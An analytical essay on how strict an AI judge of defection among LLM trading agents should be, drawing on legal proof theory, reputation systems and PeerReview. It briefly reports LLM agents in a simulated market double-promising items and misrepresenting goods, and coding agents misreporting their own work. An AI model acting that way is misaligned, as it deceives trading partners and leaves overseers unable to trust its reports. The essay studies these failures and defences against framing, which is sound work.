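# How strict an AI judge's standard of evidence should be when it decides who has defected

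## What an AI judge of defection decides, and how it can be wrong

An AI judge of defection is an AI system that decides whether another agent kept or broke an agreement, and whose finding changes how others treat that agent. The agents are mostly programs built on large language models (LLMs), which now buy, sell and negotiate for people and firms. Defection, a term from game theory, means breaking an agreement or a shared norm for one's own gain at others' expense. An agent found guilty may face a sanction, which means losing part of its score, losing trade, or losing its place in the market.

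Suppose a seller's agent in a second-hand goods market lists a phone and accepts an offer of $200. A few hours later it accepts $210 from someone else. The first buyer's agent reports the seller for breaking the deal, and the platform's language model must decide whether to lower the seller's standing.

Double promises of this kind occur readily in simulation. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace of 100 LLM agents that list goods, haggle, and rate and report one another. The software does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so a careless or greedy seller can accept several. All five models tested tried to promise one item to more than one buyer, without being told to cheat. The platform's ownership records show whether a double promise occurred, and an LLM grades only what depends on reading text, such as an agent's boast of reviews it never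 had. Those grades were for research and had no consequences for the agents, unlike the verdict in the phone case.

The judge has to decide whether the seller promised the same phone to two buyers, and whether doing so broke the deal. The seller may own two identical phones. The first buyer may have backed out in a private message. Or the first buyer's agent may work for a competing seller and have invented the complaint.

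### Who the judges are

Until recently, people mostly did this work. *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (Tsurel, Doron and colleagues, 2020) described how marketplaces such as eBay and Amazon handle complaints. The buyer and seller first try to settle the complaint themselves, and if they fail, the platform decides, typically through a human arbiter.

Some platforms now use a language model for part of this judging. According to Agoragentic's *AI transparency*, a notice from a marketplace for agents' services, Anthropic's model Claude reviews a listing once enough users have flagged it, and a low enough score can suspend the listing automatically. In disputes over money, Claude only advises, and either a fixed recovery rule or a human administrator must move the funds. The notice guarantees no formal human appeal unless a contract requires one. *Agoran* (2025) describes a prototype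 marketplace for running 6G mobile networks, in which an arbitrating LLM warns agents that send borderline messages and temporarily reduces the influence of those that send malicious ones. Similar systems also judge human traders. Morton's *eBay Uses AI To Detect Sellers Skirting Cancellation Policies* relays a complaint from an eBay seller who received an AI-generated warning about a cancelled order and who says, without corroboration, that there had been no cancellations.

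Reputation services collect opinions and may leave the verdict to the reader. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain and compatible chains, lets clients post scores for agents in a public registry. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 pieces of feedback by May 2026. The registry keeps no official overall score. Each reader chooses which clients and kinds of feedback to count and averages the scores, so the program that does the averaging is in practice the judge.

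Agents can also judge each other without a central authority, as they do in RepuNet, a system for groups of LLM agents that Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) present in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (MAS stands for multi-agent system). After each dealing, an agent writes a short description of its partner and scores it between −1 and 1, taking its earlier opinion into account. It then decides whether to keep that partner. If it reacted well or badly to the encounter, it may pass its opinion on to a third agent. A longer version of the paper under the same title (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) explains what the listener does with such gossip. The listener rates the story on a five-point scale from "very uncredible" to "very credible", weighing the gossiper's own reputation and the share of earlier gossip that it found unreliable. It then revises its score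 for the absent agent, and if the two have dealt before, it may cut the tie. Every step is carried out by prompting a language model, with no formula and no fixed amount of evidence that an agent must have before it drops another.

Ren and colleagues tried this on 20 agents in three games. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. In the last five rounds, agents cooperated 93% of the time with RepuNet and 9% without it. Removing only the gossip lowered cooperation to 90%, so most of the effect came from first-hand experience.

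*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that RepuNet relies on seeding the group with altruistic agents, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma half of the 20 agents were indeed instructed to be altruistic and cooperative. Reputation also did much less in CoopEval, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation that Tewolde describes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation), LLM agents scored 0.072 with no mechanism, 0.321 when they could see a partner's recent history, and 0.227 when they could also trace the histories of that partner's earlier partners. Those agents had raw histories but no agreed norm for reading them. Cooperation rates also don't measure how many honest agents lost standing. A first-hand verdict has little room for error about what happened in a game where each player learns the other's move, but it has a good deal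 more in the phone market.

### The two errors, and how often to expect them

A judge's finding can turn out in four ways:

| | The seller defected | The seller kept its deals |
|---|---|---|
| Judge finds defection | Correct conviction | False conviction |
| Judge finds no defection | Missed detection | Correct clearance |

Complaints to platforms contain both errors. Some misled buyers stay quiet, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that never learns whether a seller's claims were true and can only count complaints. If the platform cuts ratings in proportion to complaints, an honest seller's rating never reaches the top but settles near 1 − cp/ρ, where c is the severity of the penalty, p the rate of mistaken complaints and ρ the speed at which ratings recover. So a penalty harsh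 enough to deter liars also hurts honest sellers. The paper proposes ignoring complaints up to a level slightly above what honest sellers usually draw. A higher level would protect honest sellers more reliably but let more small lies through.

How often a finding of defection is right depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of defectors among the agents the judge evaluates. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accused defected than if it did not.

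Suppose 1,000 sellers are reported for promising one phone to two buyers, and 100 of them did so. The evidence is a record of two accepted offers on one listing. Such a record exists for 90 of the 100 defectors, and also for 90 of the 900 honest sellers, who had a second phone or a buyer who backed out. A judge that convicts on this record convicts 90 defectors and 90 honest sellers, even though the record is nine times as probable for a defector as for an honest seller (90% against 10%). The odds of defection after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by this likelihood ratio of nine, so they rise from 1:9 to 1:1.

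The base rate of defection also varies with the instructions agents are given. In BazaarBench, when agents had ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the item was missing or worse than described, compared with 33.4% when agents were instructed to exploit other traders. These are shares of deals, not of accused agents, but if they were the base rates, a conviction based on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 would be right about 62% of the time in the first market and 82% in the second. False reports lower the base rate among accused sellers by bringing more honest ones before the judge, who then convicts more of them on the same evidence.

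### Standard of proof and burden of proof

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the judge finds defection. A judge might convict whenever defection is more likely than not, or only when it is close to certain. A familiar argument for a high standard is the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Yang and colleagues' platform applies a crude numerical standard of proof by ignoring complaints below a certain level.

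The burden of proof determines which party loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. The 90 guilty and 90 honest sellers show why a judge needs this rule as well as a standard of evidence. If the standard is "more likely than not", the evidence falls exactly on the threshold, so the seller keeps its standing if the buyer carries the burden and loses it if the seller does. Missing evidence raises the same problem. Suppose the first buyer backed out in a message that the platform has since deleted. The platform may require near-certainty to convict, but the honest seller still loses if the platform presumes that a missing message never existed.

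Agoragentic has made this kind of choice for new listings. When its AI reviewer is unavailable, a listing should wait for a human before going live, so the missing review delays the seller.

### Proof, testimony and logs

How hard a standard is to meet depends on the kind of evidence available. Self-verifying proof is evidence that anyone can check without trusting whoever presents it. Suppose the seller's agent signs its promises with a private cryptographic key. It promises the phone with a certain serial number to the first buyer, to keep, on Friday, and promises the same phone to the second buyer on the same terms. The seller cannot honour both promises, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the seller's key signed them, even if a rival presents them.

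The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a related way to check whether an agent did a job properly. A hash, a short digital fingerprint, would commit to all the information a validator needs to run the job again. Anyone with access to that information could in principle repeat the check, but a reader who doesn't repeat it must trust the validator.

Testimony is a claim whose weight depends on the honesty and accuracy of whoever makes it. The first buyer's report is testimony, and for now so is nearly everything in the ERC-8004 reputation registry. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7% of the feedback on Ethereum had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task, and the share was higher on the two other chains they studied. The standard's separate registry for independent checks was not yet in use on any of the three. The accused agent's own account is also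 testimony. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a count by Tang and colleagues in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes they found across 20,574 coding-agent sessions.

Logs, which are running records of what agents did, fall in between, because their reliability depends on who keeps them. BazaarBench's log records every action, with the agent, the time and the result, including attempts that the platform blocked. The researchers' own software keeps the log, and the researchers gain nothing from a false entry. In a real market, the platform or the seller's owner could keep the log. If the accused party can edit it, it is little better than testimony. To tell these cases apart, a judge needs the chain of custody, the documented history of who made, held and could have altered a piece of evidence. Even an accurate log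 may not record the fact in dispute. BazaarBench marks a sale as complete once both sides confirm it, which does not by itself establish that the buyer got the phone.

### Framing and provocation

An adversary who knows what evidence the judge looks for can manipulate that evidence. Framing means using false reports or records to make an honest agent appear to have defected. In the phone market, a competitor could frame the seller by inventing the first buyer's complaint. Framing costs very little on ERC-8004, because a plain average with almost no limit on scores lets one entry ruin any agent's average. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and by their arithmetic a single score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. The median cost of posting one score ranged from $0.0027 to $0.055, depending on the chain.

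Provocation means inducing an honest agent to commit a real act that looks like defection out of context. The competitor poses as a buyer and agrees to buy the seller's phone for $200. It then writes to the seller outside the platform that it no longer wants the phone, but leaves the accepted offer standing. When the seller accepts $210 from someone else, the competitor reports the seller. Both promises are genuine and validly signed, and the log is accurate, but it omits the message that would clear the seller. Signed promises therefore protect the seller well against an invented sale but hardly at all against provocation.

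A rival can also cheat first and then report the retaliation. LLM agents are easy targets for this because, in experiments cited by Ren and colleagues, they often defected permanently after one betrayal. Whether the retaliation is itself a defection depends on the norm in force. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) compares several norms, including Simple Standing, under which only defection against an agent in good standing is bad, and Image Score, under which any defection is bad. A judge that follows Image Score will always convict the provoked agent. A rival can also benefit from a report that involves no framing or provocation. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) screens for one such pattern, in which an agent names another as its competitor and later reports it for something borderline.

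### Four views on the standard

One view is that the judge should convict once the expected harm of letting a defector go exceeds the expected harm of punishing an innocent agent. A stricter view is that it should convict only on independently checkable proof, however much testimony points the same way. A third would choose whichever standard best induces agents to keep their agreements and go on dealing with one another. A fourth replaces the single verdict with trust that falls gradually as suspicion grows. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a service of this kind, Cairn, in which only sustained evidence drives a score confidently low and ratings lose half their weight every three days.

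Much of the disagreement is over facts. If agents seldom accuse falsely, a market can rely on testimony to convict, and demanding cryptographic proof mainly helps defectors. That demand seems much more reasonable if rivals lie whenever it benefits them, but it assumes that someone can protect agents' records from tampering. Views differ on whether a gap in the record should count against the accuser or the accused. Another question is whether a language model instructed to convict only on strong evidence actually does so.

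## The view that the cost of each error sets the standard

One way to set a standard of proof is to compare the harm done by the two possible errors. Blackstone's figure of ten to one dates from his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* in the 1760s. Matthew Hale had said five about a century earlier, John Fortescue had said twenty in about 1470, and the medieval Jewish jurist Maimonides had said a thousand. Benjamin Franklin later said a hundred. Johnson (2016) points out in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* that nobody wants courts to acquit exactly ten guilty defendants for every innocent one they convict, and that people quote the maxim to express a general preference for acquitting the guilty over convicting the innocent. Deriving a standard of proof from the maxim, however, requires taking the number seriously, usually as a ratio of harms in which one false conviction is as bad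 as ten missed detections.

### From a ratio to a threshold

Let C1 be the cost of a false conviction, C2 the cost of a missed detection, and p the probability, given all the evidence, that the accused agent defected. A judge that convicts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. A judge that clears the agent is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C2. Convicting is the cheaper choice when

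p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to p > C1/(C1 + C2).

If wrongly finding a defection is ten times as bad as missing one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5, which is how lawyers often read the "preponderance of the evidence" standard in ordinary civil cases. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2018) collects the ratios that American courts have cited and converts them into thresholds in this way.

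Only the ratio of the costs matters, so doubling both doesn't change the threshold. *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle* (Epps, 2016) quotes Louis Kaplow, who uses this point against the common argument that severe penalties demand a strict standard. He argues that severity makes wrongful acquittals more troublesome too. When a platform suspends sellers for longer because their frauds have grown larger, both costs have probably risen. If it lengthens suspensions while the frauds stay the same, the cost of a wrongful suspension (C1) rises, but the cost of wrongly clearing a seller (C2) rises only to the extent that the extra weeks prevent further fraud. In that case the platform may well need more evidence than before.

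The law professor John Kaplan published the formula in his 1968 article "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process". Two years later, Justice John Harlan cited it in *In re Winship*, the case in which the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal trials.

The simple form leaves out the value of correct verdicts. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) gives a fuller version, in which C1 is the value of acquitting an innocent defendant minus the value of convicting that defendant, and C2 is the value of convicting a guilty defendant minus the value of acquitting that defendant. Either difference can be negative. Kaplan saw that a penalty may be too severe even for the guilty, in which case acquittal is better at any probability of guilt. If a platform's only sanction is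 permanent removal, that could be too severe for a single late delivery, and better evidence of the late delivery would not make removal the right choice.

The harm from an error also differs from case to case. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, a set of lecture notes from 2012, quotes Kaplan's opinion that the required probability should vary with the crime and even with the defendant. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe answered in 1971 that lawmakers should use such a model to set one standard for the whole system, and the Supreme Court later held that both sides must know in advance how the risk of error will fall. A platform can partly meet both demands by publishing a separate standard for each sanction. The MIT notes give a reason for this. When a civil court refuses compensation, the injured party is left with the loss, so someone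 bears it whatever the court decides, whereas a criminal court that declines to punish one person does not punish another. In the phone case, the platform might use a threshold of 0.5 to decide who bears the buyer's loss, and lower the seller's standing only if the probability that the seller defected is above 0.91.

Two further omissions are harder to fix within the formula. It allows only conviction or clearance, with nothing in between for an agent that is probably guilty. It also treats the number of defections as fixed, although the standard may change how agents behave. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) makes the best threshold depend on this effect.

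### A market of 1,000 agents

Suppose a market has 1,000 agents, 50 of them defectors (all figures here are invented). Each independent witness reports a real defector with probability 0.8. A witness reports an honest agent with probability 0.02 if framing is rare, and 0.2 if framing is easy. Self-verifying proof exists against 30% of the defectors. Because keys leak and software has bugs, false proof also exists against 1 honest agent in 10,000. A missed detection counts as a loss of 1, and a false conviction as a loss of 10.

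| The judge convicts on | Missed detections | False convictions, framing rare | Total cost, framing rare | False convictions, framing cheap | Total cost, framing cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One witness | 10 | 19 | 200 | 190 | 1,910 |
| Two witnesses of two | 18 | 0.38 | 21.8 | 38 | 398 |
| Four witnesses of four | 29.5 | 0.0002 | 29.5 | 1.52 | 44.7 |
| Self-verifying proof only | 35 | 0.095 | 36 | 0.095 | 36 |
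| Nothing (it convicts nobody) | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Requiring two witnesses works best when framing is rare, and accepting only proof works best when framing is easy. Requiring just one witness is worse than having no judge in both markets, even though the witness is right about 98% of honest agents in the market where framing is rare.

Likelihood ratios explain the pattern. The odds that a randomly chosen agent is a defector are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A threshold of 0.91 means odds of 10 to 1, so the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of at least 190. When framing is rare, one report has a ratio of 40 (0.8 divided by 0.02), which is too low. Two reports have a ratio of 1,600, which is more than enough, so requiring more unanimous witnesses mostly lets defectors escape. When framing is common, each report has a ratio of only 4. Three reports reach 64, and four are needed to pass the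 threshold, with a ratio of 256. Self-verifying proof has a ratio of 3,000 in either market.

When framing is easy, the judge does better to ignore four witnesses' reports and wait for proof, even though the reports alone pass the threshold. This is because missing proof is itself evidence. Three in ten defectors leave proof behind, so an agent with no proof against it is a little less likely than average to be a defector. Once the judge counts this, four reports without proof bring the odds to about 9.4 to 1, just under the required ten. Convicting on either proof or four witnesses has a total cost of 36.8, slightly more than convicting on proof alone. When framing is rare, a combined rule works well, and convicting on either proof or two witnesses lowers the total cost to 17.3.

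The best rule depends on the rate of false reports, which lies between 2% and 20%. Among the rules in the table, requiring two witnesses is best up to a rate of about 3.5%, requiring four is best from there to about 16%, and accepting only proof is best beyond that. A market with four witnesses could also require only three of them to agree. When framing is rare, the cost of this rule is 9.3, lower than for any rule in the table, because a defector no longer escapes when one witness stays silent. When framing is common, the cost is 267.

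### When one framer controls the witnesses

A judge can validly multiply likelihood ratios only if the witnesses err independently. If one rival runs all four accounts and files the same report from each, the four reports carry no more information than one. In the cheap-framing market, a judge that treats them as independent calculates a 0.93 probability that the accused is a defector, when the true probability is 0.17. If this happens in every case, the rules that require two or four witnesses give the same results as the rule that requires one, and each costs 200 when framing is rare and 1,910 when it is cheap. The rule that accepts only proof still costs 36.

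A framer can do this damage without controlling every case. If a rival controls all the witnesses for 1 honest agent in 100 in the market where framing is rare, any rule that relies on unanimous witnesses, however many it requires, produces 9.5 more false convictions, at a cost of 95. Every such rule is then worse than convicting nobody. The two-witness rule loses its advantage over proof alone once a rival controls all the witnesses for about 1 honest agent in 670.

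So a judge should care more about whether witnesses are independent than about how many there are. Posting scores on the ERC-8004 registry is so cheap that a second, third and fourth false report add almost nothing to the expenses of someone framing another agent. Honest witnesses can also share a mistake. Four buyers' agents that run on the same language model may all misread the same ambiguous message from a seller, and their four reports are then worth little more than one.

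### Why 0.91 does not mean ten missed detections per false conviction

DeKay shows that the same threshold can produce any ratio of errors, so a judge with a threshold of 0.91 won't necessarily miss ten defectors for each honest agent it convicts. The ten in the formula is how many times worse it is to convict an honest agent than to miss a defector. The ratio of errors also depends on how well the evidence separates defectors from honest agents and on how many of the accused are defectors.

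The invented market already contains several ratios of missed defectors to false convictions. When framing is rare, the two-witness rule meets the threshold and misses 47 defectors per false conviction. When framing is easy, the four-witness rule meets the threshold before the judge allows for missing proof, and misses 19 per false conviction. The rule that accepts only proof misses 368.

False convictions can also outnumber missed defectors, even when the platform counts the harm of a missed defector as 1 and that of a false conviction as 10. Suppose that a platform hears complaints against 1,000 sellers, of whom 900 defected, and that some record exists against 891 of the defectors and 50 of the 100 honest sellers. A seller with such a record is a defector with probability 0.947, so the platform convicts. It misses 9 defectors and convicts 50 honest sellers, which is more than five false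 convictions for every miss. This is still the right choice by the platform's own valuation, because the total harm from its errors is 509, compared with 900 if it had cleared everyone.

Justice Harlan wrote that a lower standard of proof would free fewer guilty defendants and convict more innocent ones, and DeKay agrees. Harlan did not promise any particular ratio of these errors, though some readers thought he had. DeKay objects to seeking a fixed ratio, but not to using probability thresholds. So an auditor who has a perfectly accurate count of an AI judge's errors still can't tell from that alone whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. The auditor would also need to know the base rate and the quality of the evidence.

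### Whether ten to one is the right ratio

Most Americans don't share Blackstone's preference. Garrett and Mitchell, in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, surveyed more than 12,000 people and found that a majority considered false convictions and false acquittals equally bad. In the market where framing is rare, this disagreement would hardly matter, because requiring two witnesses is the best rule in the table at every ratio from one to about thirty. The survey majority, Hale, Blackstone and Fortescue could all agree on it. In the market where framing is easy, the majority's ratio of one favours four witnesses, and any ratio above about four favours proof alone. At Maimonides's ratio of a thousand to one, the best policy in that market is to convict nobody.

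Daniel Epps, a law professor, disputes the usual reason for preferring a high ratio. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) notes that the principle became prominent partly because death was once the only penalty for many crimes. The modern argument is that a false conviction does more harm than a false acquittal. Epps replies that this may be true of each case without showing that a system built to favour acquittal is better, even for the innocent. If courts convict rarely, legislators may maintain deterrence by making punishments harsher, and innocent people who are convicted then suffer more. If the standard lets crime increase, there will be more arrests and trials, and the number of false convictions can rise even as the rate falls. The same could happen on a platform. If a stricter standard halves the share of accused honest agents that are convicted, but three times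 as many honest agents are accused, 50% more of them are convicted than before. Epps adds that when people believe courts seldom convict the innocent, anyone convicted carries a heavier stigma.

Epps's critics accept much of his method but dispute how he weighs the effects. Johnson argues that many of the pressures Epps describes would exist whichever error a system tried harder to avoid. John Bronsteen and Jonathan Masur, drawing on research into happiness, reply that being convicted at all affects a person's well-being much more than the length of the sentence, so the innocent people who escape conviction gain more than those still convicted lose from harsher sentences. That reply is harder to apply to a seller's agent, because its owner loses trade for roughly as long as the suspension lasts. Epps has since conceded that he did not show the principle to be harmful on balance. He claims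 only to have made it plausible that the side effects outweigh the direct protection, and he thinks it premature to change any rule. This leaves the formula intact but weakens the case for setting C1/C2 to ten without considering side effects.

In *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008), the philosopher Larry Laudan proposes estimating the harms by comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted with their risk of becoming the victim of someone a court wrongly acquitted. Under the two-witness rule, 18 defectors escape. If each goes on to cheat one of the 950 honest agents in the invented market, an honest agent's chance of being cheated is about 1.9%. Its chance of being falsely convicted is 0.04% if framing is rare and 4% if framing is easy. An honest agent therefore has reason to want a laxer standard of evidence when framing is rare and a stricter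 one when it is easy.

Laudan (2018), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, puts numbers into Kaplan's formula. He estimates that a wrongly acquitted serial offender commits 1.2 serious crimes over the next three years, and a wrongly acquitted first-time offender 0.4. He counts a false conviction as 2.2 harms, one to the person convicted and about 1.2 from the crimes of the real culprit, who remains free. The resulting thresholds are 65% for serial offenders and 85% for first-time offenders. He would keep proof beyond a reasonable doubt for first-time offenders and lower the standard for serial offenders.

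Those inputs are open to dispute. Georgi Gardiner's reply to Laudan, *In Defence of Reasonable Doubt* (2016), criticises his use of crime statistics, according to Pardo's *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof* (2026). Pardo, an evidence scholar, also objects that Laudan assumes a precision no court can achieve. If a judge could tell exactly whether the evidence had reached 65%, a jury would have nothing left to decide. If the judge could not tell, a precise standard would still not produce a precise pattern of errors.

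The calculation also needs changes before it fits agents. In Laudan's cases somebody committed the crime, so a false conviction leaves the real culprit at large. In the phone case, the seller may have had a second phone. Then there is no culprit, and a false conviction does less harm than Laudan's figure implies. But if a rival framed the seller, the rival is the culprit, and the conviction rewards it.

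Lower standards for repeat offenders are also dangerous in a market where framing is easy. With Laudan's thresholds and the invented figures, a judge would need four reports to convict an agent with a clean record but only three to convict one with a previous conviction, so each successful framing would make the next one easier. Laudan's argument assumes that the record identifies people who really did offend before. That assumption is much safer for a prisoner with several convictions than for an agent with a few bad reports.

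### Convicting from group statistics

The formula uses a probability regardless of where it came from. Suppose an operator runs 100 sellers' agents on the same model. A damaged log shows that 95 of them promised one phone to two buyers, but not which 95. Each agent therefore has a 0.95 probability of being a defector, which is above the threshold of 0.91. Convicting all 100 costs 50, for the five honest agents, and clearing them all costs 95. Under the formula, the judge should therefore convict all 100, even though it has no evidence about what any particular agent did.

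Most people find this kind of verdict unacceptable. In the best-known example, the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses in a town, and an unidentified bus causes an accident. Few people would hold the company liable on that figure alone, even though it exceeds 50%. Yet they would accept the word of an eyewitness who identified a Blue Bus, even if such a witness is right only 70% of the time. Philosophers call this the proof paradox, and Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, treats it as a test of whether proving something means only showing that it is probable.

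Several philosophers conclude that a statistic about a group is not enough to convict one of its members. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in the 1980s that evidence against an individual must have a suitable causal connection to what that individual did. The eyewitness's report has such a connection if the sight of a Blue Bus caused it, but the company's market share does not. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that the difference lies in sensitivity, which means roughly that if the accused had not done it, the evidence would probably have been different. If one of the 95 agents had kept its deals, the judge would still have faced almost the same statistic and convicted it anyway. An agent in that position also has little reason to keep its deals. Gardiner argues in *The Reasonable and the Relevant* that proof consists in ruling out the relevant ways in which an accusation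 could be false, and a group statistic does not rule out that this agent is one of the honest five.

Testimony is not always more sensitive than statistics. A rival's paid witness would have reported the seller whatever the seller did, so that report is no more sensitive than the operator's 95% figure. Someone who refuses to convict on the statistic because it is insensitive should be just as hesitant to convict on reports in a market where framing is easy.

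Defenders of probability have an answer that keeps most of the mathematics. In *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, Cheng replaces the fixed threshold of 0.5 in civil cases with a ratio that compares the probabilities of the two sides' accounts, and argues that this explains the Blue Bus case. A similar approach works for the 100 agents. The damaged log is about as probable if a given agent is one of the honest five as if it is one of the 95, so its likelihood ratio for that agent is about one. The high probability that the agent defected comes from the base rate. A platform could therefore require a minimum likelihood ratio from evidence about the accused agent itself, whatever the base rate. It would then sometimes clear agents that it should convict by its own cost estimates, and it would have to accept those errors in order to judge agents one at a time.

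Pardo denies that there is a paradox to solve. In his account of American trials, judges and juries compare the two sides' explanations, and they judge evidence by how well it supports one explanation over the other, not by whether a probability passes a threshold. On this account, the Blue Bus case seems to contain too little evidence to decide either way. Pardo adds that American courts do not draw the philosophers' line between statistical and individual evidence. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court allowed a group average to establish liability to individual plaintiffs. Enoch and Spectre replied that their theory concerned bare base rates, and that the statistics in *Tyson Foods* served to prove the circumstances. Pardo finds the distinction unclear, since the average was evidence of the central fact in dispute. Even if he is right about courts, a platform that runs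 on scores can't always leave a case undecided for lack of evidence. The platform may have little besides the operator's rate, and software will readily turn that rate into a verdict.

Agents that share a model can resemble one another more closely than bus drivers who share an employer, so a fact about the group is sometimes evidence about each member. If the operator instructed all 100 agents to accept every offer they received, the instruction helps to explain what each of them did, much as Thomson's causal test requires. The judge would then only need to find out which agents received a second offer. The 95% is also direct evidence about the operator, and the judge can sanction the operator without knowing which five agents kept their deals. This doesn't work when the agents share a model but have 100 different owners, because five of those owners would lose trade over deals that other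 people's agents broke.

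## The view that only independently checkable proof should convict

A judge that convicts only on independently checkable proof would clear all 100 of the operator's agents, because no evidence ties any particular agent to a double promise. It would also disregard complaints, ratings and gossip, however many arrive and however well they agree. This discards less information than it seems to, because a complaint is very weak evidence when lying carries no penalty.

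If false scores cost as little to post as they do on the ERC-8004 registry, rivals may complain about honest sellers as readily as cheated buyers complain about dishonest ones. If they do, the likelihood ratio of a complaint falls to about one, and no number of complaints can meet the standard. The platform can't safely rely on past rates of false complaints, since rivals may have had less reason to lie when it measured those rates.

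A liar without the seller's key can't forge two incompatible signed promises from the seller, so the proof-only rule cost the same in the invented market whether framing was rare or easy. Proof also limits the harm a bad judge can do, because any agent can repeat the check and nobody has to accept a verdict from a judge that is biased, bribed or swayed by a well-written complaint.

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built a working system, PeerReview, on this principle. It can catch a single offence, whereas reputation systems, they point out, typically catch only repeat offenders and can let a coalition of cheats denounce an honest participant.

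### How PeerReview catches a double promise

PeerReview is for networks of computers, or nodes, whose owners may not trust one another. Each node should follow a known program. It is correct if it does and faulty if it departs from the program, by accident or on purpose. In the paper's toy example, a server has 10 units of storage to lend. It grants a client's request if enough units are free and otherwise makes the client wait. The client sends a release message when it has finished. If the server grants 8 units to one client and 5 to another at the same time, each grant looks proper to the client receiving it, and neither client can see that the server has promised 13 units. The phone seller's double promise has the same structure.

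First, every message must leave a signed trace. Each node has a private key tied to its identity. Before the server sends a grant, it logs the grant and attaches to the message a signed fingerprint of its log up to that entry. The client also logs the grant and returns a signed acknowledgement with a fingerprint of its own log. An entry for a received message must include the sender's signed fingerprint, so a node can't log messages it never received.

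The fingerprints form a hash chain. The hash of entry k is

h(k) = H( h(k−1) ‖ s(k) ‖ t(k) ‖ H(c(k)) ),

where H is the hash function, s(k) is the entry's number, t(k) its type and c(k) its content, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Each hash depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. The log then no longer matches the fingerprints that the node has already signed and handed out, and the mismatch proves tampering.

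The server might instead keep two logs, one showing only the grant of 8 units and the other only the grant of 5. PeerReview therefore assigns each node a set of witnesses, which are other nodes in the network. The clients pass the server's signed fingerprints to its witnesses, which require one continuous log containing all of them, so two separate logs won't pass. If the server produces a single log that shows both grants, the witnesses replay it. They start a copy of the reference program from a saved state, feed it the requests in the log, and compare its responses with the server's. The reference program would have made the second client wait, so the replay shows that the server deviated from it.

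*The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, a short companion paper by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, calls such evidence a "signed confession". To convict a node, a witness has to pass on the signed log, so that every other node can repeat the comparison instead of relying on the witness's word.

Each node labels every other node "exposed" if there is proof that it misbehaved, "suspected" if it has not acknowledged a message or answered a witness's demand, and "trusted" otherwise. Correct nodes can refuse to deal with a suspected node until it answers. So PeerReview does penalize nodes without proof, though an honest node can end the penalty by responding. Haeberlen and colleagues tried this on a simulated video-streaming network of 100 clients, each of which had to forward part of the video to others. When one client forwarded nothing, the others stopped sending it the video. A client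 that forwarded only when challenged still received most of the video, but it had to send more data than if it had cooperated.

### Two guarantees and what they cost

PeerReview guarantees that if a node's misbehaviour affects a correct node, the correct nodes will eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one of the faulty nodes involved, though it may be an accomplice rather than the node that started the misbehaviour. It also guarantees that correct nodes never expose another correct node or suspect one forever. A correct node can always defend itself by producing its log and answering challenges.

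Both guarantees rest on assumptions. The program must be deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs. Messages between correct nodes must eventually arrive. Attackers must be unable to break the hash function or forge a correct node's signature. Each key must belong to one lasting identity, or an exposed node could return under a new name. Witnesses need a copy of the program that the node should be running, and either the node or at least one of its witnesses must be correct.

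If that last assumption fails, PeerReview may miss a fault, but it still exposes no correct node. Blackstone wanted courts to err in the same direction. To catch every fault, the nodes must exchange a number of messages that grows with the square of the network's size, which limits the strict version to some hundreds of nodes. If the operators accept a small probability of missing a fault, the overhead grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. The overhead is noticeable even in a small network. In a replay of one day's traffic from a 25-user email system, five witnesses per node raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. A market as large as the ERC-8004 registry, which has 170,000 agents, would need the version with less overhead, which would lead to missed detections but not false convictions.

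### When two signatures are enough

When two signed statements contradict each other on their face, nobody needs to replay anything to confirm the contradiction. Ethereum's designers used this fact to decide when to confiscate money from validators, who deposit coins for the right to vote on which version of the blockchain is final. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) proposed rules for that voting.

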